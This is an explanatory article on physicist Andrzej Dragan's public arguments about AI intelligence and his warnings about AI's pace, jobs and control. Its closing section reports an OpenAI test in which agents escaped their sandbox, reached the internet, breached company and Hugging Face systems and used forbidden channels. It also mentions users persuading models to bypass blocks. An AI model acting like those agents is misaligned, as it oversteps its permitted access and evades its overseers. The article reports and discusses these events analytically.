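# Andrzej Dragan's public warnings about artificial intelligence

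## Who Andrzej Dragan is and how he came to speak about AI

Andrzej Dragan is a Polish theoretical physicist, photographer and film-maker who has become one of Poland's best-known commentators on artificial intelligence. He is a professor at the University of Warsaw, where he leads a group working to combine relativity with quantum theory. In October 2025 he published *Quo vAIdis*, a book on whether the systems behind programs such as ChatGPT are truly intelligent. He thinks they are, and much of his worry about AI follows from this view.

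Before AI, Dragan had a conventionally successful career in physics. According to a short biography from Politechnika Śląska, the Silesian University of Technology, he held a scholarship at Oxford, worked at Imperial College London and the University of Nottingham, wrote 60 scientific papers, and won prizes from the European Science Foundation and the Foundation for Polish Science, among others. He is also a Visiting Research Associate Professor in Singapore, according to the Centre for Quantum Technologies' profile *Andrzej Dragan*. On his Warsaw web page, he writes of his field, "I do anything quantum & relativistic".

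Many Poles first knew Dragan as a photographer. His portraits, whose subjects include the director David Lynch, bring out every scar, wrinkle and protruding bone, and photographers named the processing style the "Dragan effect". The British magazine *Digital Camera* chose him as its Photographer of the Year. Dariusz Bochenek (2013), in a profile that the website Culture.pl updated in 2020, describes his later move into film. His first short, *Hierarchy Lost*, is about a man who discovers the theory of everything, and a later one is about time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. In 2020 he directed a segment of an HBO Polska anthology. According to Bochenek, Dragan insists in interviews that he remains a physicist above all and that photography and film are hobbies he might tire of at any moment.

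### Faster-than-light observers

His most disputed work in physics is a proposal he made with Artur Ekert, one of the inventors of quantum cryptography. The mathematics of special relativity allows both observers slower than light and observers faster than light, and physicists normally discard the faster ones. In *Quantum principle of relativity* (2019), Dragan and Ekert kept both and argued that some of the oddest features of quantum theory then follow from relativity: events that nothing determines in advance, and particles that move along many paths at once.

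Physicists usually discard the fast family because of a problem with cause and effect. Two ordinary observers can disagree about which end of a faster-than-light particle's journey came first, so what one records as an emission the other records as an absorption. Dragan and Ekert (2022) write in *Reply to the comment on "Quantum principle of relativity"* that nothing in the receiver's past then fixes the moment of arrival. The physicist Rindler rejected such signals for this reason, arguing that the large-scale world shows no uncaused events, so nature must somehow prevent such signals. Dragan and Ekert replied that many quantum events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, seem to have no cause, so at that scale an arrival without a cause looks like a correct prediction.

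The physicists Grudka and Wójcik objected in *Galilean invariance without superluminal particles* (2021) that the derivation has a hidden assumption, that faster-than-light observers exist. Dragan and Ekert answered in *Reply to Galilean invariance without superluminal particles* (2022) that the assumption is not hidden. They argued that the principle of relativity puts no limit on an observer's speed, so anyone who wants a limit has to add it. They also argued that some observers who move slower than light outside a black hole's horizon would have to move faster than light inside it, so physicists cannot discard half of the solutions everywhere.

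Another critic, Horodecki, asked whether relativity alone could yield the whole of quantum theory. In a second *Reply to the comment on "Quantum principle of relativity"*, Dragan and Ekert (2023) conceded that deriving randomness and superposition does not mean that every formal part of the theory can be derived the same way. The reply refers to "several fundamental aspects" of the theory, where a year earlier they had written of its "basic laws". The dispute has continued since. In 2023 they and three colleagues extended the proposal to three dimensions of space, and the title of one response states its conclusion: *The (1+3)-dimensional 'quantum principle of relativity' is Einstein's principle of relativity* (2024).

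Asked in June 2026 whether anyone had shown the work to be worthless, Dragan replied that there were now five papers and that the first had drawn four or five critical comments, none of which had convinced him and his co-authors. He called this a healthy situation for an unexpected proposal in physics. Although the merits of his work on light have no bearing on whether he is right about language models, the exchange shows how he argues. He picks out something that nearly everyone excludes and demands that they justify excluding it.

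### *Kwantechizm* and the move to AI

Dragan found a general readership with *Kwantechizm, czyli klatka na ludzi* ("Quantechism, or a cage for people"), published in 2019, with a second edition in 2022. The cage alludes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's rats, which learned to press a lever for food and took no interest in the box around them. According to Dragan, people show much the same lack of interest in the universe. The book has no formulas, and its drawings look like hasty sketches. Dragan introduces the physics almost incidentally, between stories of how he learned hypnosis, misled ants and tricked people using phone boxes.

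Michał Borek (2021), in *Pułapka na ludzi myślących*, a review for a Polish journal of philosophy and science, compared Dragan's book with Richard Feynman's memoirs and praised its physics without reservation. But he found its treatment of religion and philosophy one-sided to the point of being infantile, and listed serious historical errors: a false account of the Galileo affair, misquotations of Einstein, and distorted stories about Gauss and Faraday. Borek wrote from a pontifical university, so readers can somewhat discount his complaint about religion. His affiliation has no bearing on the historical errors, which matter especially in a book that urges its readers to check what they are told.

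Through this book, Dragan had an audience and a recognisable style before he had much of a reputation on AI. Event organisers' introductions show the change of subject. When he was due to speak at the Futurist of the Year congress in Warsaw in April 2024, the biography in Nicolaus Copernicus Superior School's *Prof. Andrzej Dragan* covered relativity, quantum theory, photography and music videos, but did not mention AI. The Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit, a technology conference in Warsaw, first presented him as a guest who would upset people's picture of the universe. Two years later it invited him back for a keynote, this time promoting him as a speaker on AI. *Always the provocateur, prof. Dragan uncompromisingly tears down our illusions*, the announcement of that keynote, dates his move into the subject to the time between the two invitations. Because it is publicity copy, it is decent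 evidence of what he had become known for, but not of what he thinks.

Much of his commentary on AI comes from long video conversations in Polish. He has appeared on Kanał Zero and Imponderabilia, and he debated the novelist Jacek Dukaj under the title "The End of Man" on the channel mk_thisisit, according to TubeGraph, a site of machine-made video summaries. He also continued to lecture on physics. On 6 September 2025, a month before his AI book came out, he gave the open popular lecture at the congress of Polish physicists in Katowice. Kajewski and Zajdel (2025) report in *49. Zjazd Fizyków Polskich w Katowicach 2025* that his topic was quantum phenomena and their paradoxes.

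*Quo vAIdis* followed in October from the Kraków publisher Otwarte. By December, the computer scientist Janusz Zalewski had reviewed it for the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), the country's association of computing professionals. He started the book in a bad mood. He had just watched Dragan on television, where he found Dragan's pronouncements pretentious and the interviewer fawning, and had concluded that a man who talks loudly, fast and with total confidence is not necessarily right. He began to change his mind a few pages in, and his review, PTI's *Quo vAIdis* (2025), ends by calling the book a real pearl.

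In early June 2026 Dragan opened an account on Wykop, a Polish site where users share and discuss links, and announced a question-and-answer session for 24 June. He wrote in a post on his profile, *andrzejdragan*, that he had for some time been doing what he could to limit his public presence, but would gladly make an exception for Wykop's users. The post received more than 1,500 upvotes in a day.

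Dragan has only partly withdrawn from popularising science. When a user in *AMA Andrzej Dragan zapraszam do zadawania pytań* wished him further success at it, he thanked the user and joked that he was counting on his colleagues for that, since he had already talked more than enough. His own news was about some physics he had avoided until he needed it for a project, a paper with a student on detecting quantum entanglement across a black hole's horizon, and an album of his old portraits.

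### What kind of authority he has

Dragan is a physicist who programs and reads about AI, but he is not a specialist in machine learning, the branch of computing that builds systems which learn from data. The Centre for Quantum Technologies' list of his publications, which runs to 2022, contains only physics, and the research he described on Wykop four years later was also in physics.

Dragan told Wykop's users that in the last century he was active on the Amiga demoscene, a subculture of hobbyists who competed to make the most striking animation and music on a home computer. *Quo vAIdis* opens with a program he wrote in his youth, which developed by a kind of evolution and arrived at a clever behaviour he had not thought of. An evolutionary program typically tries out random variations on a strategy, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats this many times. Its author writes the scoring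 and the variation but not the winning strategy. This is a single anecdote about a small program, but the experience was useful for someone who later argued that people have built machines whose workings they do not understand.

The best outside judgement of how well Dragan understands modern AI comes from Zalewski, a computer scientist. He has read a great many books like Dragan's and found the explanations in this one more exact than any he had seen before. He singled out how simply Dragan explains neural networks. His praise carries some weight because he began the book annoyed with its author and had every reason to look for mistakes. He complained that the book gives no sources, and wrote that he would immediately throw out any student who brought him a draft like that, whatever it contained.

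Zalewski, like Borek in reviewing *Kwantechizm*, trusts Dragan to explain how things work but criticizes his handling of facts. Zalewski objected to the missing sources, and Borek caught him repeating mistaken history when he wrote about subjects outside physics. Dragan's explanations of how a network learns therefore deserve a good deal of trust, because physicists use that kind of mathematics every day. His claims about what a given experiment found, or what AI companies are about to do, need checking against the original source, and his training gives him no special standing on jobs or politics.

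### Neural networks, language models and AGI

The second part of *Quo vAIdis* explains neural networks, starting with the simplest and working up to the design behind ChatGPT. The argument about machine intelligence is hard to follow without some of this background.

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a "weight" for the strength of that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ produces f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is the function and b is one more adjustable number. A single unit can do very little. Large networks have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by programmers. During training, the network produces an answer, a formula measures how far off it was, and backpropagation works out how much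 each weight contributed to the error, so that the computer can adjust each weight slightly to reduce it.

A large language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of Poland is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the real text continued with "Warsaw" and the model had given that a probability p, its error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. To write, the model picks a next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which lets the network determine which earlier words matter most for each prediction.

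A chatbot is a language model with some further training and an interface. PTI's *Życie ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2025), an article on living with AI, describes two kinds of further training. In supervised learning, the model imitates examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it adjusts to people's ratings of its answers. The article adds that in everyday Polish, "artificial intelligence" mostly means these chatbots. Dragan's warnings are also mainly about chatbots and the models they run on.

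Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI defines it in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that Doligalski (2024) gives to business students in Warsaw in *Sztuczna inteligencja*. A system with no body might meet the first definition but not the second, because much paid work is physical, such as fitting a boiler or lifting a patient out of bed.

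## Why he argues that language models are intelligent

In the preface to *Quo vAIdis*, Dragan asks whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence. Janusz Zalewski summarizes his answer in a review for PTI's *Lektury obowiązkowe* ("Required reading"). Dragan begins with a program of his own that surprised him, then describes how people could trick ChatGPT, and asks whether it is only a parrot. His answer draws on analogy, self-teaching and data compression. In the second part of the book, on neural networks, he tries to persuade the reader that the models of 2025 do far more than manipulate statistics.

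### A program that surprised its author

Dragan tells of a program he wrote in his youth that evolved a trick he had not thought of. The story bears on an old objection to machine intelligence, that any cleverness in a program belongs to whoever wrote it. Aleksander Piecuch (2024), of the University of Rzeszów, raises this objection in *Komputery nie myślą* ("Computers don't think"). He lists things that people call intelligent, such as automated homes, burglar alarms and guided missiles, and asks whether the intelligence is really theirs or belongs to the people who put it into the algorithms.

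A thermostat's intelligence belongs to the engineer who decided when the heating should come on, whereas nobody had the winning idea in Dragan's anecdote until his program found it. But an evolutionary program can find a trick by trying random variations and scoring the results, without understanding why the trick works. The anecdote therefore shows that a program can contain a solution its author didn't have, but not that the program is intelligent.

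### Is ChatGPT a parrot?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. It expresses the view that a language model only recombines patterns from its training text, with no grasp of meaning. In Zalewski's summary, Dragan turns this into the testable question of whether the system picks correct answers out of an enormous store of existing data or can solve problems that were not in its training set.

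Piotr Durka, a member of Dragan's faculty, offers some of the best evidence for the parrot view in the Polish discussion. In *Sztuczne inteligencje i biologiczne mózgi* (2025), he contrasts a student who has only read a book of problems and their answers with one who has at least tried to solve them. He cites a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, who made small changes to standard test problems, such as different names or numbers, and found that the models' scores clearly fell. Someone who has learned to work out the cost of 12 apples can also work out the cost of 17, so the drop suggested that the models were partly reproducing steps from their training text. Durka notes in a footnote that the paper came out just before OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, so his evidence concerns the models of 2024.

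His second example comes from image recognition. Changing a single pixel in an X-ray of a healthy lung can make a network classify it as pneumonia. A radiologist would never make that mistake, so the network must be using different features of the image. This is a good reason not to infer understanding from a high average score, since a network can get most cases right by relying on patterns that have little to do with the disease.

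Dragan's reply to the parrot view begins with analogy. According to Zalewski, he uses experiments to argue that an AI tool's quality depends largely on its ability to recognise analogies, and that this ability lets it handle problems whose exact wording it has never seen. The book gives no references, so readers who want to check the experiments have to find them themselves.

Piecuch's article happens to contain a good illustration of how a computer can find an analogy. In 2013 a Google team led by Tomas Mikolov refined a way of representing each word as a list of numbers, typically 100 or 300 of them, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. "House" ends up near "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage". It is then possible to do arithmetic on words:

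brother − man + woman = sister

The subtraction removes what is male from "brother", and the addition puts in what is female. The program extracted the rule that a sister relates to a woman as a brother does to a man from ordinary text, without anyone typing it in.

Piecuch takes such examples as support for his conclusion that computers "only count". They do count, but here the counting produces an analogy. Early in the article he also quotes a psychologist's definition of intelligence as the ability to see relationships and use them to solve problems, which is close to Dragan's own. His case depends more on another definition he quotes, which ties intelligence to typically human cognitive processes. No machine could meet that definition, whatever it did, so using it assumes from the start that machines aren't intelligent.

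The next step in the book is self-teaching, which for a language model means practice at predicting missing words. Durka calls this "autocomplete on steroids". The text provides the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and training can use almost everything people have written. Piecuch lists learning without human intervention among the things AI cannot do, but later in the same article he describes a kind of training in which a system finds patterns in raw material with no human involvement.

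Neither Piecuch nor Durka mentions Dragan by name, and both wrote before *Quo vAIdis* appeared.

### Intelligence as data compression

Compression is the most ambitious part of the argument, because it offers a way to measure intelligence. Dragan's example is Copernicus, who worked from the same observations as earlier astronomers but described the motion of the planets much more simply. In the old Earth-centred system, every planet's path included a circle tied to the Sun's yearly motion. Copernicus had the Earth orbit the Sun, and that single yearly motion replaced all those circles.

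The history is a little less tidy than the example, because Copernicus kept to circular orbits and had to add small extra circles to make them fit. His system was not much easier to calculate with, and it was Kepler's ellipses that later made the description much simpler. But the example does show how a shorter description can also predict something new. If Venus circles the Sun, it should show a full set of phases, like the Moon, which the old system did not allow. Galileo saw those phases through a telescope in 1610, decades after Copernicus died.

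A language model predicts the next word, and a compressor can use those predictions to shorten a file by giving likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. The ideal code for a word with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The program that unpacks the file runs the same model, so it can rebuild the same codes at each point and recover the words.

Suppose that a crude predictor gives each correct word a probability of 1/1024. Since 1024 is 2 to the tenth power, each word takes 10 bits to store, and a text of 1,000 words takes 10,000 bits. A better predictor gives each correct word a probability of 1/16. Each word then takes 4 bits and the whole text 4,000, making the file 60% smaller. Reckless guessing does not help, because a word that the predictor gave a one-in-a-million chance takes about 20 bits when it appears.

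Training a language model reduces −log₂ p, apart from the choice of logarithm base, so training it to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. Predicting well sometimes requires working something out, as in the sentence "The train left at 14:20 and the journey took 95 minutes, so it arrived at". A program that uses only which words tend to go together has to spread its probability over many possible times. One that can add puts nearly all its probability on 15:55, so it needs almost no bits to encode the answer.

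### The Hutter Prize

The Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's announcement for one of Dragan's talks links his view of intelligence to the Hutter Prize. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set up this competition in 2006 because he thought that compressing text very well requires intelligence. Entrants now compress a file of one billion bytes from the English Wikipedia. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record by compressing it to about 110.8 million bytes, roughly a ninth of its original size.

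That total includes the program that unpacks the file. Without this rule, an entrant could hide the whole text inside the program and submit an empty archive, and the program would simply reproduce the text from memory. The rule also keeps out large language models. GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of the first ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 billion bytes, 350 times the size of the file. The winners are therefore small programs tuned to one kind of text, so a place in the Hutter rankings is a poor guide to the broad ability Dragan has in mind.

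It makes more sense to compare a large model's size with that of the text it learned from. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion pieces of text. The weights take up around 140 gigabytes and the text perhaps 60,000. Models memorise some passages, but this one could have stored only a small part of its training text word for word. It had to store the rest of what it learned in a more compact form.

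### From compression to new problems

Software can compress text without understanding it. The program that makes a zip file looks for strings of characters that have already occurred and replaces each repeat with an instruction such as "copy 12 characters from 300 back". It can shrink a novel to less than half its size, even if the novel is in a language the programmer cannot read. The regularities it finds are of no use for answering a question about the plot.

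Dragan could reply that compression is a matter of degree and that a zip program has a very small amount of intelligence. A machine-made summary on TubeGraph attributes a similar claim to him, that an algorithm which compresses data is showing intelligence. He can define the word that way, but every laptop since the 1990s has had this kind of intelligence, and it is nothing to worry about. His larger argument therefore also requires models to have found structure that still works on new problems.

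The Unique Games Conjecture, which the theoretical computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, provided a severe test of this. It concerns a problem like painting a building in which every room must be one of a fixed set of colours. Each rule links two rooms, so that choosing a colour for one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one room, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if they clash. The hard case is a building where no colouring obeys them all. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a building where 99% of the rules can hold together from one where at most 1% can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

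Many results about approximation depended on the conjecture. For a range of practical problems, people use fast methods that get within a known distance of the best answer. If Khot was right, doing even slightly better is NP-hard too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof produced by AI on 6 October 2026, with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, judged the construction in the proof to be completely new.

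This refutes the version of the parrot view that Dragan set out to answer. No training set contained the proof, because nobody had found one. It was also more than text that sounds like mathematics, since Lean would have rejected that. Moshkovitz's judgement counts against the objection that the system stitched together existing proofs. If "recombining patterns" is defined broadly enough to include inventing a new construction, then human mathematicians do it too, and the phrase no longer distinguishes machines from people.

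The proof also contradicts Piecuch's prediction that AI will not generate any scientific idea or concept. He included it in a list of AI's limits compiled from articles about early versions of ChatGPT, but unlike some other items, he did not confine it to GPT-3 and older models. Piórkowski and Gajer, writing in Poland in August 2025, expressed doubt about what AI could prove and gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026.

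Durka's point that these systems are uneven holds up better. One proof shows what an AI system can do at its best, not how often it understands an ordinary user's question, and a system can reason through one problem and fall back on a familiar pattern in the next. The proof also doesn't show that Dragan's explanation is right. AI companies also train models by rewarding them for correct solutions, so the models' skill in mathematics may come as much from this training as from compressing text.

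### "The End of Man": Dragan and Dukaj

Dragan had defended the same definition of intelligence in his debate with the novelist Jacek Dukaj. According to TubeGraph's summaries, American and British regulators had recently approved a gene therapy for sickle cell disease, which dates the debate to around the beginning of 2024, well before the book. The summaries are a reasonable guide to the topics and to who took which side, but not to anyone's exact words, because a machine wrote them.

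Dukaj defined intelligence as operations on symbols. TubeGraph reports him arguing that intelligence began when *Homo sapiens* first used and exchanged symbols, and that knowledge then built up from person to person through operations too complex for any single mind to be aware of them all. The definition fits a legal system or a stock exchange, which can produce results that nobody in them planned or fully follows. It also includes a pocket calculator but excludes a crow that works out how to reach food without using symbols.

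Dukaj illustrated his definition with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he looks up the shapes and copies out the replies the book prescribes, and the people outside believe they are talking to someone fluent. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Dukaj instead used the room as an exact picture of intelligence. Dragan replied that a definition that makes the room intelligent is nonsense. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to see analogies or, more precisely, the ability to compress data, which can be measured.

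Dragan's definition may not let him dismiss the Chinese room so easily. Suppose the rulebook lists every possible question with its answer. Such a list compresses nothing, so by Dragan's standard the room would be unintelligent, as he says. But no such book could exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of them are gibberish, but even the sensible ones would be far too many to print. A rulebook that fitted into a room and could still answer new questions would have to capture the structure of Chinese, and of much that people discuss in it, in a small space. That is compression, so by Dragan's own standard the room as a whole ought to count as intelligent. He may have had only the list in mind. If not, he was dismissing in the room the same compression that he accepts as intelligence in ChatGPT.

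### Minds, brains and conscious experience

Searle's example is persuasive largely because the man does not experience the symbols as meaning anything. Dragan avoids this objection by treating intelligence and consciousness as independent. According to TubeGraph, he says compression algorithms display intelligence without having awareness or emotions. Piecuch does not separate the two. Consciousness, emotion and empathy head his list of what AI lacks, and he concludes from the whole list that it is hard to call a computer intelligent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what "intelligent" means. Even if Piecuch is right that ChatGPT feels nothing, Dragan could still be right that it solves problems by finding their structure.

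Dragan nevertheless seems to think that a mind does not have to be made of living tissue. According to TubeGraph, he predicts that people will learn to reproduce the brain in silicon before they can travel far into space. By then, he expects, humanity will have left its "meat stage" behind and been replaced by beings with no biological matter. This assumes that a mind depends on how a physical system is organised, not on what it is made of. Many philosophers hold this position, but the evidence about language models does not prove it.

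Durka uses the worm *C. elegans* to illustrate how hard that prediction would be to fulfil in practice. The worm is about a millimetre long and has exactly 302 neurons, whose connections are the same in every worm and do not change. Biologists have had a complete map of those connections since 1986, but after more than 25 years of attempts, nobody has reproduced the worm's basic behaviour in a computer. A human brain has more than 86 billion neurons, wired differently in each person and constantly changing. Durka also recalls that the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that a brain could be built within ten years. The Human Brain Project received around a billion euros and did not deliver one.

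All this makes copying a brain look very distant, but it barely weakens the argument of *Quo vAIdis*, which does not require anyone to copy one. Durka himself says that comparing AI directly with the brain makes as much sense as calling aeroplanes artificial birds, since nobody expects an aeroplane to lay eggs. Dragan could use the same comparison to support his argument, because aeroplanes fly without being copies of birds.

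The debate also covered whether a machine could feel pain. According to TubeGraph, which does not make clear who was speaking, there was then no scientific reason to attribute feelings to AI, though experimenters might one day build networks and inflict pain on them to see how they react. It would be hard to tell a real feeling from an imitation, because a language model learns from millions of descriptions of pain by people who felt it, and can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels anything. The proposed solution was to understand the mechanisms of pain and consciousness first, and then look for them in the machine. This is sensible, but scientists do not yet agree on what those mechanisms are, even in people.

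### What would happen to people

The title of the debate referred to the human species. Dukaj argued that natural evolution had in effect ended for *Homo sapiens*, because technology now changes people faster than the survival of the fittest does. He thought people would inevitably alter their genes until they were no longer *Homo sapiens* in the traditional sense. According to TubeGraph, Dragan doubted that this would happen, because by the time people could exchange "one meat into another" there might be no organisms left to improve.

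Dukaj was gloomy about strong AI. He imagined people living as subordinates of non-human beings, and thought only a catastrophe that returned humanity to the Stone Age could stop this. Two years earlier, Dukaj (2022) had described a gentler path to a similar outcome in *Sztuczna inteligencja – koniec naszej podmiotowości?*. In this account, AI is neither malicious nor run by tyrants. People hand decisions over to it because its decisions are more rational and more profitable, and they gradually stop directing their own lives. He wonders whether anyone will mind in two or three generations.

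If the summaries are right, Dragan was much less troubled and observed that most species go extinct. According to TubeGraph's machine-generated summary, he also called himself irresponsible and said he was interested in physics out of pure curiosity, not in the good of humanity. It is unclear from the summary whether he was joking.

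## His warnings about pace, work and control

Dragan has given most of his warnings in long Polish videos. A lesson plan by Doligalski sends students to two of them. In one, Dragan talks with Tomasz Czajka, a programmer who worked on spaceflight software at SpaceX, and Krzysztof Stanowski, the journalist who founded Kanał Zero. The other's title means "We are breeding a species that will dominate us intellectually". Both date from 2024 or earlier, because the plan describes the European Union's AI law as still in preparation.

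Channel editors usually write such titles, and a name after a colon does not prove that the words are Dragan's. The Polish wording is milder than it may sound in English. *Intelektem* means "in intellect", so the title predicts that AI will outthink people, not that it will rule them. *Hodować* is the verb for raising cattle or growing bacteria, which people do without designing every part. That fits Dragan's interest in programs that surprise their authors.

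The comparison with a species can also mislead. Animals fight to stay alive because natural selection favoured those that did. A language model did not evolve this way, and whether it resists being switched off depends on how people train it and what they ask it to do.

Zalewski, Doligalski and the publicists of the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit describe Dragan, but none quotes the Stanowski conversation or his interviews on the channel Imponderabilia. Their accounts and the summaries of the Dukaj debate are enough to reconstruct some of his warnings, but not to show when he changed his mind about any of them.

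### How soon

A written date or probability for AGI from Dragan is hard to find. The closest is his ranking in the debate with Dukaj, where he put artificial minds before distant space travel because, according to TubeGraph, he thinks space travel is the harder technology. That ranking is consistent with AGI arriving in five years or in fifty.

Czajka is much more specific. In another programme, which TubeGraph summarises, he predicts that personal computers will be smarter than their owners by 2030, that intelligent robots will outnumber people on the streets by 2035, and that computers will control most of the economy by 2050. He made these forecasts years ago and now thinks they were too cautious. The dates are Czajka's, though Dragan may agree with some of the forecasts.

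According to TubeGraph, Dukaj mentioned much shorter forecasts in his debate with Dragan. These put the technological singularity, the point at which AI could improve itself at an exponential rate, two or three years away, and Dukaj described them as very optimistic. The debate took place around the beginning of 2024, so the forecasts pointed to 2026 or 2027.

Electricity supply could slow AI's progress. According to TubeGraph, the debate with Dukaj touched on the possibility that companies such as Microsoft would build their own nuclear reactors to power ever larger data centres. Microsoft has since signed a twenty-year contract for power from a Three Mile Island reactor that its owner plans to restart. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so better software alone may not sustain the present pace.

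### Work, science and art

The same debate covered jobs. According to TubeGraph, AI was already replacing people at some tasks and would be able to replace them at more each year. The debate also included a prediction of an "automatic scientist", a program that produces scientific statements on its own, and a claim that examples already existed. The summary does not make clear whether Dragan or Dukaj said this, so it is weak evidence of Dragan's views. Ross King and colleagues had reported one such example in 2009, a robot named Adam that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in experiments.

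Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at Dragan's university, makes a clearer forecast in Science in Poland's *Mathematics will be the first field of knowledge where AI will achieve*. He predicts that AI will first give scientists effective help in mathematics, theoretical computer science and programming, and that it is only a matter of time before it surpasses humans there. In these fields, unlike most others, a computer can often check an answer quickly, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems.

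The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture bears out his forecast for theoretical computer science. AI supplied the new construction, the part of research that many scientists consider central to their job. Laboratory science may change more slowly, because an experiment can take months no matter how quickly AI generates the idea for it.

Dragan has seen the money disappear from one creative trade, photography. In a question-and-answer session on Wykop, a user asked what he earned. Dragan replied that as a photographer he used to joke that he had the best-paid job in the world, since 1/125 of a second's work could, with luck, pay for a good car. He added that budgets like that are gone for good. He did not blame AI, and other plausible causes include digital cameras, phones and cheap online picture libraries, which were pushing prices down well before image generators became popular in 2022.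 His answers to the four comments that users rated highest in the session's first hour did not mention AI.

### From not understanding to not controlling

According to the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's announcement, Dragan points out the paradox that people have learned to create advanced AI without understanding how it works. Its example is chess programs that beat grandmasters even though their programmers may not know how to play. A publicist wrote the announcement, so the wording may not be Dragan's.

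The example is slightly exaggerated, because a programmer usually has to know the rules to tell the program which moves are legal. But the programmer doesn't need to know any strategy. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself, and within hours was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. Nobody could read how it judged positions directly from its millions of weights.

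The argument that we may not control AI systems because we do not understand them needs further premises. A chess program can beat its author every time and remain harmless, because it can only choose moves and its author can close it in the middle of a game.

For people to lose control of an AI system, it must keep pushing towards a result they do not want, even when circumstances change. It also needs power, such as money, access to computers, or people who act on its suggestions. Finally, people must fail to stop it, because they do not notice in time, cannot intervene, or depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Not knowing how a system works makes these conditions harder to rule out, but does not mean they are met. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

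The debate with Dukaj supplied some of what the chess example lacks, because it dealt with systems that have both a goal and some power. According to TubeGraph, the discussion covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and can make payments and pursue a general goal such as earning money. Such an agent may find ways of making money that no entrepreneur has considered, and the person who asked it for profit might dislike them.

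One of the speakers also argued that AI's role as a tool is not an equilibrium, so a disturbance could quickly reverse the relationship and leave AI controlling people. On this view, human control is like a marble balanced on top of a dome, which rolls away when pushed instead of returning to its place. The argument would suit a physicist like Dragan, but the summary does not say whether he made it.

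The dome comparison fits only if each loss of control makes the next one more likely. This could happen in a company that dismisses its accountants and then has nobody who can check the program that replaced them. It doesn't have to happen where people find a fault and tighten the limits, as engineers do after an air crash.

In the lesson plan, Doligalski tells students that wise people once agreed on four barriers: never connect AI to the internet, never let it learn about people and their psychology, never let it learn to program, and never give the public uncontrolled access. According to the plan, AI companies then broke all four. Doligalski doesn't name anyone who made this agreement, so the history is doubtful. The list is more useful as a description of what makes AI powerful. A chess program can work offline, has no information about people and cannot write code, while many of today's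 agents can go online, write code and draw on a vast amount of text about human behaviour.

In naTemat's September 2026 interview *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*, Marcin Marciniak, a mathematician and dean at the University of Gdańsk, describes an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test from that July. He says agents got round the limits of their test environment, reached the internet, which nobody had intended, and breached parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also communicated through forbidden channels and went beyond their assigned tasks. The activity ended only after monitoring systems detected it and the security team intervened.

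Marciniak concludes that the OpenAI agents exceeded the testers' expectations but did not take control. He said people could ultimately have shut the agents down, though the response is not always immediate. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. The incident supports the premises about unwanted behaviour and access to computers, but gives less support to the premise that people will be unable to intervene, because in this case they did.

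People can also give AI bad goals. In an interview by Czarnecka (2026), *Czy AI nas zabije?*, Sankowski warns that models are already quite effective at attacking computer systems, and that users can persuade some of them to bypass their built-in blocks. Giving users better control over AI would not help prevent this, because a model that helps a criminal in this way is already under the criminal's control.

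### Are the warnings marketing?

Marciniak does not deny that AI can be dangerous, but he is suspicious of the timing of the warnings. He told naTemat that they usually appear when a company is about to launch a new model, and that a sceptic should ask whether this is coincidence or clever marketing. His interviewer had just seen an advertisement for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which people gave spoken commands to a huge screen that did everything for them.

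The pattern is hard to interpret because AI companies now launch models so often that a warning on a random day has a good chance of falling near a launch. Marciniak offers no count showing that the warnings cluster around launches more than chance would predict. The incident he describes happened even if he is right about the companies' motives.

His remarks answered a question about people who build AI, so they are not a reply to Dragan, who is known for his books and talks rather than for selling a model. Dragan has had a book to promote, though. In his review for PTI, Zalewski complained that Dragan had repeatedly shown its illegible black cover to the camera during a television interview. Dragan's interest in selling the book is a reason to check what he says about AI, as it would be for any author, but it is much smaller than a company's interest.

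The Polish critics who name Dragan have mostly objected to things other than his warnings. Zalewski disliked Dragan's manner and missing references, but his review does not mention any warning about loss of control. Dukaj argued with him directly about the definition of intelligence and was more pessimistic than Dragan about living alongside stronger machines.

### Manipulation

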